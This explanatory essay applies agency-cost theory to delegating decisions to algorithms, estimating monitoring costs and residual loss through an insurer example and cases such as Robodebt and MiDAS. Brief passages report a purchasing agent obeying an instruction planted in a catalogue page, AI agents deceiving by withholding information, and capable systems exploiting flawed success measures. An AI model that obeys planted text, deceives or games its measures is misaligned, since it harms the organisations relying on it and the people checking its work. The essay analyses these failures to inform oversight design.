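# Agency costs of delegating decisions to algorithms: how much monitoring to pay for and what loss remains

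## What agency costs are and why an algorithm has them

An agency cost is what a person or organisation pays for letting someone else decide on its behalf. The term comes from the economics of the firm. Shareholders own a company but leave its running to managers, who know the business better and do not always want the same things. So the shareholders pay for audits, set budgets and link managers' pay to profits. Even then, the managers make some decisions that the shareholders would have made differently with the same knowledge. Agency costs include both the money spent on these precautions and the money lost through those decisions.

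Software now makes many of these decisions. Suppose an insurer buys a model from a supplier and lets it decide 100,000 claims a year. The insurer is the *principal*, the party that delegates a decision, and the model is the *agent*, the person or thing that decides on the principal's behalf. The insurer can pay people to test the model, check its decisions and watch for trouble, but at some point it has to stop adding checks and accept the mistakes that remain. The economics of agency offers a way to work out where that point is, if the theory applies to software at all.

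### Three costs

The standard definition comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which describes an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that "involves delegating some decision making authority to the agent". Agency costs are the sum of three things. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to keep the agent's conduct in line. *Bonding costs* are what the agent's side spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad conduct. For the insurer, these are the costs of the supplier's guarantees, which the supplier will presumably recover in the price. *Residual loss* is the money value of the harm the principal still suffers because some of the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served it best.

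A footnote in Jensen and Meckling's paper defines "monitoring" to include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. A rule that the model may not settle a claim above a certain sum without a person's approval is therefore monitoring. It has a cost even if nobody is billed for it, because every large claim that the model would have settled correctly has to wait for approval. Jensen and Meckling make the same point about contracts that restrict a manager, since restrictions that prevent some kinds of harm also rule out some opportunities.

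The other footnote defines the divergence behind the residual loss as the divergence left over "given the optimal monitoring and bonding activities". An insurer that adds up the cost of last year's bad decisions has not yet found its residual loss, because a cheap check might have stopped some of those decisions, and their cost comes from monitoring too little.

Monitoring takes several forms. *Validation* means testing whether the model is fit for this particular use, before the insurer relies on it and again after each change. Some of the evidence may come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that testers use to score systems. *Review* means checking a single decision before it takes effect. The reviewer may be a person or an *automated checker*, which is software, often another AI model. An *audit*, by staff or outsiders, examines the system or a sample of its decisions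 to judge how it performs.

The loss that remains after all this depends on the *error rate* (*e*), the share of the model's decisions that are wrong before any review, and the *catch rate* (*c*), the share of wrong decisions that review finds and corrects. A wrong decision that takes effect because no check stopped it is an *escaped error*. An insurer that reviewed all of its 100,000 claims a year would still have 100,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) escaped errors. Because a reviewer's time costs as much on a right decision as on a wrong one, reviewing a decision saves more than it costs only above a *break-even error rate*.

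### Why the right amount of loss is rarely zero

Jensen and Meckling work with a simple case. An owner who runs her own firm pays a full dollar for every dollar she spends on a grander office. Suppose she sells part of the firm to outsiders and keeps a fraction α. She still enjoys the whole office but now bears only α of its cost, so she spends more on it. The outsiders can spend an amount *M* on monitoring to hold her back. Write *F*(*M*, α) for the perquisites she can still take, and V̄ for what the firm would be worth with no perquisites and no monitoring. The firm is then worth

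V = V̄ − F(M, α) − M.

The paper assumes that more monitoring reduces *F*, but by less with each further dollar. Monitoring is worth buying for as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. (In the full solution the contract stops slightly short of the point that maximises the firm's value, because the manager's pleasure in her office counts for something too. A claims model enjoys nothing, so this complication falls away.)

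The insurer's problem has the same form. If we ignore bonding, it wants to minimize *M* + *L*(*M*), where *M* is what it spends on monitoring and *L*(*M*) is its resulting yearly loss from bad decisions. The total is smallest where one more dollar of monitoring reduces the loss by exactly one dollar. If each dollar achieves less than the one before, some loss will usually remain at that point, and removing it would cost more than it would save. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero, a case Jensen and Meckling also allow for.

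A positive residual loss is therefore not in itself a sign of inefficiency. Jensen and Meckling argue that the loss looks wasteful only in comparison with a hypothetical world where compliance is free or cheaper. Calling it waste on those grounds is like calling our world inefficient because iron ore is scarce here and would be free in an imagined one. They use the economist Harold Demsetz's name for this mistake, the "Nirvana" form of analysis. A critic who can identify a feasible arrangement that would cut agency costs by more than it costs to run may fairly call the present one inefficient, but must then explain why the better arrangement has not already replaced it.

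The insurer should take less comfort from this argument than a company's founders could. The argument assumes that the party that sets up the relationship bears all of its costs, and so has every reason to keep them down, but a claimant whom the model wrongly refuses bears part of the insurer's. It also assumes that people have already worked out how much to monitor. Jensen and Meckling state this assumption openly and set out to explain the contracts that result. The assumption is reasonable for joint-stock companies, whose faults Adam Smith was already describing in 1776, but not for an organisation that installed its model last spring and has not had time to find a better arrangement. The passage on optimality shows that some loss is compatible with good management, but it gives no reason to believe that an organisation's actual loss is the right amount.

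### An agent that wants nothing

An obvious objection to applying agency theory to software is that software has no interests of its own. Jensen and Meckling derive agency costs from the assumption that principal and agent each pursue their own utility, so the agent will sometimes serve itself instead of the principal. The claims model has no utility to pursue, so it cannot shirk. On this view, its mistakes are an engineering problem, like the error of a badly calibrated scale, and describing them in terms of agency adds nothing.

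The objection is right that an algorithm has no motives, but residual loss does not require one. It is the gap between the decisions the agent makes and those that would have served the principal best, whatever the cause. Jensen and Meckling note that agency costs arise in any joint effort, including the writing of their own paper, where neither author was clearly the other's agent. In corporate law, Goshen and Squire (2017), in *Principal Costs*, divide the costs of control into those that come from conflict and those that come from competence, and they argue that a firm bears such costs whoever is in control. The clerks who used to decide the insurer's claims also made honest mistakes, and its directors would too if they decided the claims themselves.

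Delegating to an algorithm can create agency costs even though the algorithm has no interests of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), describes delegation to an artificial agent as a principal–agent problem "without divergent interests". It attributes the residual loss to gaps in specification, in information and in the observation of what the agent does. They present this as their own synthesis, not a measured result, and list as an open question how much harm an unreviewed action does in practice, which they say no one has measured. The division is still useful, and other work adds detail to it.

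The first problem is specification, because a principal can seldom write down everything it wants. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt treats this as the heart of what computer scientists call the alignment problem. Kolt recounts Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that the purpose we put into a machine may be "merely a colorful imitation" of the one we desire, and Stuart Russell's later description of one of the most common ways this happens. The designer leaves something people care about out of the objective, and the system finds a solution that pushes the missing thing to an extreme. Our insurer wants to pay valid claims, refuse fraudulent ones, treat like cases alike, keep its good customers and stay out of trouble with its regulator. Its supplier has to train the model on something countable, such as the total paid out. If the objective omits goodwill, the model that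 scores best may be one that refuses every claim it can find grounds to refuse, even though nobody involved is lazy or greedy.

The information problem differs from the one in the older theory, where the agent knows something the principal does not, as a dishonest mechanic does. Dowding and Taylor (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* that with a complex model, there may be nobody who has the relevant knowledge, because the model relies on patterns that no person has noticed. They imagine a viewer who likes action films and a recommender that has learned to look for pictures of flames, smoke and damaged buildings. The two criteria select much the same titles among films the viewer already knows, but different ones as the range widens. A claims model might likewise have learned that claims with many photographs are usually valid. That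 rule could work well for years, then fail when the insurer releases an app that prompts every customer to attach six photographs.

Hidden action arises first from volume. At 100,000 claims a year, the model decides about 270 a day, and staff will look closely at few of them. Staff are also less likely to hear about overpayments than wrongful refusals, because overpaid customers have no reason to complain. More is hidden when AI agents plan and carry out whole tasks, since between instruction and result they may visit websites, send messages and create other agents to help. Kolt asks whether those helpers should answer only to the agent that created them or also to the person who gave the original instruction, and the law of agency has no complete answer.

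### Which remedies are left

Remedies that work through an agent's interests fail if the agent has none. Kolt examines the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and doubts all of them to some degree. Bonuses and profit shares do not motivate a program that does not care about money. One could program it to care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to manage. Incentives also address a lack of motivation, while an AI agent often lacks competence. A customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case would not have done better for a commission. Fines, prison and disgrace fail for similar reasons.

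A firm can still dismiss an algorithm, though Kolt notes that switching off a system may be expensive when high-stakes work depends on it. Jensen and Meckling argue more generally that managers' decisions diverge little from owners' interests when performance is easy to evaluate and a replacement is easy to find, and diverge widely when neither is true. An insurer that has dismissed its claims department and has only one available supplier has therefore raised its agency costs, even if the model has not yet made an error.

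An algorithm's lack of motives also changes what a given amount of checking achieves. Monitoring people works partly by deterrence, because a clerk who knows that a supervisor will pull one file in fifty takes some care over all fifty. The prospect of an audit does not change the claims model's decisions, so an audit improves only the decisions that somebody changes as a result of it. However, when auditors find a fault in the model, one correction can fix it for every later claim, whereas fifty clerks would each need retraining. Which effect is larger depends on whether the model's errors share a few common causes or each have a separate one.

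For Darapaneni and colleagues, the tools that remain are choosing where to require human approval, narrowing the agent's authority, testing, and auditing. Incentives also remain useful if the insurer directs them at the supplier, which is a company and strongly motivated by money.

But Kolt also has reservations about monitoring. AI agents may act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, have no clear standard for judging a single decision. Asking people to supervise a system built to outperform them is also somewhat circular, a point Kolt takes from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they can fail in the same ways, and if their presence makes everyone more trusting, a failure will do more damage. Finally, monitoring identifies problems but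 does not prevent them.

That last complaint holds only for monitoring in the narrow sense of tracking and exposing conduct. Monitoring in Jensen and Meckling's sense includes spending ceilings and approval rules, which do prevent some actions. The other complaints have most force against agents with open-ended tasks, which are Kolt's subject. Insurance claims are simpler. A competent assessor with the file and enough time can usually tell whether the decision on a claim was right, so the insurer's problems are cost and scale, and mostly not the lack of a standard.

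### Proxies that behave like motives

The claims model described so far makes errors without intending to, but that may not be true of some other algorithms. Dowding and Taylor still use the word "opportunism" for algorithmic decisions that diverge from what the principal prefers, but without its moral content. They assume, however, that the systems in question cannot form preferences of their own or deliberately hide them. Kolt, writing later, is more cautious, noting that the evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest is limited but growing, and that they can already deceive people, for instance by withholding information for strategic reasons.

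Kolt cites one result that requires no assumption about hidden aims. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied systems trained on flawed measures of success and found that the more capable ones often exploited the flaws, scoring higher than weaker systems on the measure but lower on what it stood for. An economist would recognise the same pattern in a sales manager who exploits a badly designed bonus.

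Whoever sets the monitoring budget needs to know where the system's errors fall more than what goes on inside it. A faulty scale is wrong whether or not anyone is checking, but a system trained hard against a score will tend to make its errors on things the score doesn't measure. If the insurer's tests resemble that score, the insurer will measure an error rate that is too low. The insurer also can't assume that a more capable model needs less monitoring. A simple scoring model that sorts claims by a dozen known factors has little room for these problems, while an agent that reads the file, writes to the claimant and chooses its own next step has much more.

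### What the principal cannot see, and who else the model serves

The cost of inspecting an algorithm depends on why it is opaque. Dowding and Taylor use Jenna Burrell's distinction between three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, where the supplier withholds the code and data to hold off competitors or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is technical illiteracy, where the code is open but the principal cannot read it. The third comes from the system's scale and strangeness, which prevent even its designers from explaining why it decided as it did.

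Money helps with secrecy and illiteracy, because a supplier can open its system to an auditor whom both sides trust, and the auditor can employ people who understand it. This makes an algorithm easier to inspect than an employee, whose thoughts no contract can open to inspection. Money helps less with scale. Dowding and Taylor describe ChatGPT as performing some 175 billion calculations to choose each word, and a person who traced them all would slowly repeat the work without learning what the calculations meant. A principal can insist on a simpler model that experts can interpret, but this sometimes sacrifices accuracy, so Dowding and Taylor do not treat explanation as a general solution.

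The supplier has interests even if the model has none, and the model may serve both the supplier and the customer. Dowding and Taylor call such algorithms "double agents". Their example is a shopping site that steers buyers towards goods with a higher mark-up when it could have matched their tastes more closely. The insurer's supplier might similarly tune the model to do well on a published benchmark that attracts new customers, even if it then handled the unusual claims that make up this insurer's business less well. The supplier does not fully control its product either, so some errors hurt both companies. Because of the secrecy, the insurer often cannot tell whether a bad decision served the supplier or was simply a mistake, and so whether it needs a tougher contract or more testing.

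Kenneth Arrow's classic 1968 argument is that we choose an agent for knowledge we lack, so "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". Dowding and Taylor add that even a principal with the right expertise may lack information about the particular case. An engineer who knows all about engines still depends on the mechanic who looks under the bonnet, and an engineer who insisted on seeing everything might as well do the repair. Similarly, if the insurer had an assessor decide every claim afresh, with full care, it would bear the cost of its old claims department as well as the software. These arguments rule out perfect monitoring, but they do not show that a principal should leave most decisions unchecked. A quick and fallible check on every claim may cost far less than deciding the claim, and may well be worth the expense.

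Since no single principal can see enough, Dowding and Taylor look to institutions. Airline passengers do not understand the aircraft, so they rely on regulators, inspectors and standards to make it safe. For algorithms, the equivalents would be auditors, certifiers, rating services and disclosure rules, in a market with enough suppliers to choose between. Evaluators can assess a model for buyers without understanding its internals, by varying the inputs and observing the outputs. The method comes from social science. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers identical fictional résumés under different names and found, without access to the employers' files, that applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview. An auditor could test an insurer's model in the same way, by submitting pairs of claims that differ in one detail.

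Dowding and Taylor propose such institutions but do not estimate what they would save, and they say that workable ones will have to evolve. They also hold that the best level of monitoring depends on the stakes, the cost of checking, and how well people and machines each perform the task. Outside evaluators cannot do all the work for the principal. Dowding and Taylor concede that information produced for a general audience is of limited use to someone who wants to know whether a system fits their own preferences. An insurer can buy a rating of how well a model decides claims overall, but it will have to find out for itself how the model handles its own policy wordings and the frauds common among its customers.

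## Estimating what wrong decisions cost

Before the insurer can say what checking is worth, it has to put a price on leaving the model unchecked. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of decisions, *N*, by the error rate, *e*, and by the average loss from one wrong decision, *L*. Suppose the model decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs the insurer $500. (These figures, like all the insurer's figures, are illustrative.) The yearly loss is then

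100,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $1,000,000.

Checking could save the insurer at most a million dollars on errors of this kind. That figure is not yet the residual loss, because the insurer has not bought any checks.

*L* is usually harder to estimate than the other two numbers. The insurer's ledger shows the cost of an overpayment, but it first records a wrongful refusal as a saving. The cost appears only later, when the customer complains, sues or takes next year's policy elsewhere. An insurer that counts only what it paid out in error will therefore set *L* too low, and its estimate will be worst for a model that refuses too many claims. *L* also excludes any harm that only the claimant bears.

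The average may also combine very different mistakes. If 1,900 of the year's 2,000 wrong decisions cost $200 each and the other 100 cost $6,200 each, the average is still $500, but those 100 decisions account for 62% of the loss.

### Compared with what?

Whether a loss of $1,000,000 a year justifies taking claims away from the model depends on who would decide them instead. Human handlers would cost $12 a claim, compared with $0.50 for the model, and would get 1.5% of claims wrong.

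| Illustrative yearly figures | Model, unchecked | Human handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding 100,000 claims | $50,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Loss from wrong decisions | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Total | $1,050,000 | $1,950,000 |

The model makes 500 more mistakes than the handlers would, which costs an extra $250,000, but it is $1,150,000 cheaper to run. Delegating to it saves $900,000 a year even if nobody checks its decisions.

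Residual loss is measured against a stricter standard, the decisions that would have served the insurer best. By that standard the handlers fall short too, by $750,000 a year. The choice of who decides depends on the difference between the two totals, so a director who brings back the handlers because of the model's $1,000,000 loss makes the insurer $900,000 a year worse off. The value of checking depends on all the model's errors, including those that people would also have made. If the director takes the $900,000 saving to mean that the model needs no supervision, the insurer may be passing up cheap checks on $1,000,000 of errors.

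With *L* at $500, the model remains cheaper than the handlers until its error rate reaches 3.8%. At current error rates, it remains cheaper until a wrong decision costs $2,300, when the extra half a percentage point of errors cancels out the $11.50 saved on each claim. Both limits assume that a mistake by the model costs the insurer no more than a mistake by a person. That is doubtful, because the model is much more likely to repeat a mistake.

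### Errors that repeat

Darapaneni and colleagues compare a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with a hypothetical automated purchasing agent that does the same. The agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It obeys and buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. Its authority is limited to 50,000 rupees an order, so it can overpay by at most about 8,300 rupees each time, but the number of orders is unlimited, and forty could waste about 330,000 rupees. Their formula for expected harm therefore includes propagation, meaning how far a failure spreads before somebody stops it, alongside the probability of failure, the exposure and the agent's authority.

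For the insurer, a fault that causes *n* wrong decisions a day costs about *n* × *L* × *T*, where *T* is the number of days until someone stops it. Suppose an update to the insurer's app makes the model decide one claim in twenty wrongly, on top of its usual errors. Over a full year, that would affect 5,000 claims and cost $2,500,000, or about $6,800 a day. The fault costs about $48,000 if staff stop it after a week, and about $625,000 if they stop it after a full quarter. Faster detection can therefore save a lot of money even if faults are just as frequent.

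A yearly average doesn't show this kind of loss. If the model's errors were independent, their number would hardly vary from year to year. The insurer would expect 2,000 errors, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, and in nineteen years out of twenty the loss would fall within about $43,000 of the expected $1 million. But errors with a common cause tend to occur together. If the errors on any two claims have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of claims. With 100,000 claims, a correlation of only 0.001, too small to notice by comparing pairs of files, makes the standard deviation about ten times as large.

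The average is more misleading when rare faults cause much of the loss. Suppose the model normally gets 1% of claims wrong, but each year there is a one-in-twenty chance of a year-long fault that spoils a further 20% of claims. The long-run error rate is still 2%, and the average annual loss is still $1,000,000, but the insurer loses about $500,000 in an ordinary year and about $10,500,000 in a year with the fault.

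It would also have trouble discovering this. The chance of five years in a row without the fault is 77%, and an insurer that calculated its error rate from five such years would get 1%, half the true rate. Five such years also could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a yearly chance of a fault as high as 45%.

The average is still a reasonable guide to what prevention is worth if the insurer can absorb a bad year. If a bad year would force it to raise capital or abandon a line of business, the loss is larger than the direct costs of the wrong decisions, and the insurer should be willing to pay more than the average to prevent it.

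An organisation's own records contain little about rare faults, so it has to learn from other organisations' failures. Publicly reported failures are a poor guide to how often faults happen, because faults that staff catch early don't make the news. These reports are more useful as evidence of how long a fault can last, what it can cost, and how it got past the existing checks.

### What past failures cost and why checks missed them

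Zillow, an American property company, used algorithms to forecast house prices and bought thousands of homes to resell. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow Group wrote down its housing inventory by about $304 million that quarter, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. House traders sometimes overpay by that much for one home and expect to make it up on others, but Zillow's errors ran in the same direction across thousands of purchases, so they did not cancel out.

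A price forecast is really tested when the house sells, and Zillow was buying houses three times as fast as it was selling them. Its commitments therefore grew faster than the evidence about whether they were sound. By the time it recognised the problem, it had another 8,200 houses under contract, according to Fortune (2021), and it expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow closed the business and cut a quarter of its staff. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes at length the company's second reason for closing, that the business needed more capital than it wanted to risk. The write-downs therefore measure the forecasting error better than the closure does.

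In Michigan the fault lasted much longer. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system, in 2013 to detect fraud by benefit claimants. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The 93% is a share of accusations, not of all the system's decisions, so it is not an error rate in the sense of *e*. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes state records that point to a failure in importing data. The system often accused people without all the information needed to judge them.

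Almost any human check might have exposed this, but Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged that the system had imposed large penalties automatically and that nobody had double-checked its conclusions. Appeals were the only remaining check. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises the state auditor's finding that appeals upheld the finding of fraud in only 8% of cases, which should have been a clear warning. But in 2014 the agency had also failed to give the people it accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. An agency that used the number of appeals to measure its errors would have counted only the people who knew they had been accused.

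In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which is at most $1,000 for each of the 20,000 or more people whom MiDAS falsely accused. This figure is unsuitable as *L* because the settlement was negotiated years after the event and leaves out the cost of running the system, reviewing its cases and fighting the lawsuits.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much such a figure can change. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for people who had been overpaid social security. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), it calculated debts by averaging income reported by the tax office into fortnightly amounts, without evidence of how regularly the person had earned the money. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the next six, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight of the year, including when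 they were out of work.

Robodebt's letters provided a limited check by asking people to confirm or correct their income. But this left recipients to find the government's mistake, and it dealt with debts one at a time when the fault lay in the rule used to calculate all of them. An official who checked the arithmetic of a single debt could have found it correct.

For most of the time since Robodebt began, the government's best available estimate of what its errors had cost was much too low. The government first settled with the victims in a deal that iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values at A$1.8 billion. A Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the victims' lawyers had not had, and they challenged the settlement as inadequate. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million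 in compensation on 23 June 2026, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The AAP news agency puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The lawyers running the new scheme expect to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began.

AI agents can run up losses far more quickly. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported a case in which an agent ran up a $50,000 bill (Pogorelec, 2026, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*). *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A financial-services company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts, and let it read and change its billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record instead of stopping,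 and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at only about $3.30 each. It also disrupted live transactions, and the $50,000 does not include that loss.

Churchill, whose own company runs agents, argues that a spending dashboard or a Monday report would have been useless here because the money was gone before anyone could read it. Churchill's view is that the company needed software that checked a spending limit before each call and stopped the agent when it reached that limit. The argument is persuasive in this case, since *T* was under an hour and no human routine is that fast. A spending limit would not have helped with Robodebt, though, because each debt looked normal and the error was in the method.

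Amazon's shopping site suffered several outages in March 2026, even with people between its AI tool and the site. Amazon says that one outage involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV reports that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible for an outage on 2 March that led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon denies that AI was the cause, and blames systems that let an engineer's error spread more widely than it should have. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* traces some of the company's recent failures to a missing or bypassed rule that two people must authorise code changes.

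Both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether to call an incident an AI error or a human error, and that choice affects the estimate. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools. Whoever is right, a company that records every incident involving AI-assisted changes as human error will have a low recorded error rate for its AI tools and too little reason to check them.

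### Losses along a chain of agents

Amazon's mistake went from a wiki page to an AI tool, then to an engineer, and then to the website. Systems in which AI agents hand work to one another are designed to pass work along in this way. Darapaneni and colleagues treat each handover as a separate agency relationship, in which some of what the principal wanted can get lost.

Let *e* now stand for the chance that a single step loses the principal's intention. The intention survives one step with probability 1 − *e*, and survives *k* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. The chance that it has been lost somewhere along the way is therefore

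1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

At 3% lost per step, this gives about 14% after five steps and 26% after ten.

Suppose the insurer replaced its model with five agents that in turn read the file, interpret the policy, assess the damage, look for fraud and set the payment. If each agent had a 3% chance of making an error on a claim, and any error led to a wrong decision costing $500, the insurer would lose about $7.1 million a year, more than three times the full cost of the human handlers. To keep the overall error rate at 2%, each agent could fail on only about 0.4% of claims.

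The formula assumes that the steps fail independently. If all five agents ran on the same model and always failed on the same claims, the chance of a lost intention would stay at 3%, however long the chain. If they never failed on the same claim, it would be 15%, so the formula's 14% is close to the worst case for five steps with that failure rate. Agents that fail together should still give the insurer little comfort, because a weakness that all five share is also likely to recur from one claim to the next.

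The formula also assumes that no later agent repairs an earlier one's mistake, and it counts a slightly distorted request as a ruined one. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest giving each agent no more authority than the one before it, which limits how much a late step can lose in a single action. This does not make the loss of intention less likely, and it would not have stopped the purchasing agent from placing its forty bad orders.

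The 3% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *e* for agents at work, and Darapaneni and colleagues list how agency costs build up along real chains as an open question. To get a figure for its own chain, an insurer will have to follow a sample of claims from the first agent to the last and record where errors occur.

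## Testing before use: what validation costs and what it can show

The insurer's 2% error rate has so far been an assumption. Before buying a model, an insurer has no record of the model's mistakes on its own claims, so it has to create one by running the model on claims whose right outcome it knows and counting the wrong decisions. Some parts of this work cost much more than others.

### Defining the use and finding the answers

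The insurer first has to specify which claims the model will decide, what information it will have when it decides them, and what counts as an error. For example, a payment might be $20 too high, or a correct refusal might give the claimant the wrong reason, and the insurer has to settle whether each is an error. This takes a few meetings. An insurer that skips them may spend a lot of money testing a system it is not going to use.

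The definition should include the model's settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran leading models with large computing budgets on tests in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare, and found that tests with a fixed budget can understate what a model can do. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that setting models to reason for longer reduced their accuracy in most runs. An insurer that tests with one setting and operates with another has therefore tested a different system from the one it uses.

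The insurer then needs cases with answers it can trust. A random sample of recent claims is the natural source. The handlers' decisions already on file are wrong 1.5% of the time, which makes them a poor standard for a model that is wrong 2% of the time, so the insurer pays for an independent check of each case. Each check costs $40 in our example, more than three times the cost of a handler's decision.

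Real prices depend on who supplies the answer. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) paid about £0.41 for each example labelled by three crowdworkers, and estimated that labelling one with an AI model would cost between $0.0025 and $0.36. Professional judgement costs more. *ProMedical* (2026) paid physicians $4 for each case they judged. Each question in *PLawBench* (2026) took legal experts an average of three hours to build, at a labour cost of more than 100 yuan, or about $14. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgements from practising lawyers and valued their time at about $48,500, or $16 a judgement. This figure is an estimate because many of the lawyers worked for free. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each.

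How experts are asked to judge also affects how much a tester learns for the money. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers judged them either by scoring a document against a list of criteria or by picking the better of two. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15, and took less than half the time. An insurer could use comparisons to choose between two models' letters to claimants, but not to measure a model's error rate, because the better of two decisions may still be wrong.

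### Counting errors, overall and by group

With a random sample of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error on a measured error rate *e* is about

1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

For a 2% error rate and 1,500 cases, this comes to 0.7 percentage points. The insurer would pay 1,500 × $40 = $60,000 to learn that the model's error rate is between about 1.3% and 2.7%, which puts its yearly loss between about $650,000 and $1,350,000. Since *n* is under a square root, halving the margin would take four times as many cases and cost $240,000.

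An overall error rate can hide a group of claimants for whom the model is wrong much more often. Suppose one claim in ten comes from tenants. A sample of 1,500 will include about 150 of them, and if the model gets three of those wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the tenants' error rate runs from about 0.4% to nearly 6%. To measure five such groups as precisely as the whole, the insurer would need 1,500 cases from each, which would cost $300,000 in total. If it compared twenty groups with the same true error rate at the usual 95% level, about one would still look different by chance.

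The same problem applies to the most expensive mistakes. In the earlier example, the 100 wrong decisions that caused 62% of the year's loss affected only one claim in a thousand. A random sample of 1,500 claims would contain one or two of these errors on average, but there is a 22% chance it would contain none. The insurer would then estimate the average cost of an error at $200 instead of $500. If it has some idea where the expensive errors occur, for instance among the largest claims, it should test more claims of that kind and weight the results by their true share of all claims.

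After comparing the groups, the insurer may want to let the model decide only the kinds of claim on which it did best. This is sensible, but the insurer can't use the same results to estimate the error rate for those claims. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) simulated a model that had exactly an 80% chance of being right on each attempt, with ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. By luck, the model got at least nine right on more than a third of the tasks, and its measured reliability on those was 93%. Using half the attempts to choose the tasks and the other half to measure reliability avoids this overestimate.

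### Running the test, and running it again

At $0.50 a decision, running the claims model on 1,500 test claims costs $750, or just over 1% of what the answers cost. Agents that work through many steps cost more to test, and the cost is hard to predict. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, which is less than $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 in fees to test one agent on eight of these benchmarks. But according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a single pass through GAIA, which tests web search and reasoning, can cost from $7.80 to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce twenty research papers, costs about $9,500. For software engineering, *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars,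 and a pass through a version with images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

Much of this variation comes from the choice of model. At April 2025 prices, the hardest level of GAIA cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). Even models with equal scores can differ in price. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its main index, but the average cost per task was $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable. If each claim cost as much as the average task, one pass through the insurer's 1,500 claims would cost about $4,900 with Astra and $11,400 with Fable.

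*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking was becoming more expensive overall even as the price of running a model fell. Its figures leave out the newer agent benchmarks. Testing also takes labour. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before they built shared software for it. Time can be short too. Some outside testers who examine new models for danger told Axios that they now get days to do this, when they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A buyer who relies on their findings should ask how long the testers had.

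One pass may also not be enough, because many models can decide the same case differently on different days. Write *p* for the chance that the model gets a particular case wrong, which varies from case to case. If the insurer runs *n* cases *r* times each, the variance of its measured error rate is

(Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*r*)/*n*.

Repeat runs shrink only the second term, which comes from the model's inconsistency. They can't make up for having too few cases, since a model that always fails on the same claims will fail on them again. But they are cheap wherever the answers are the main expense, because the insurer would pay for the answers only once. Eight runs of 1,500 claims would cost it $6,000 with its own model and about $39,000 at Astra's price.

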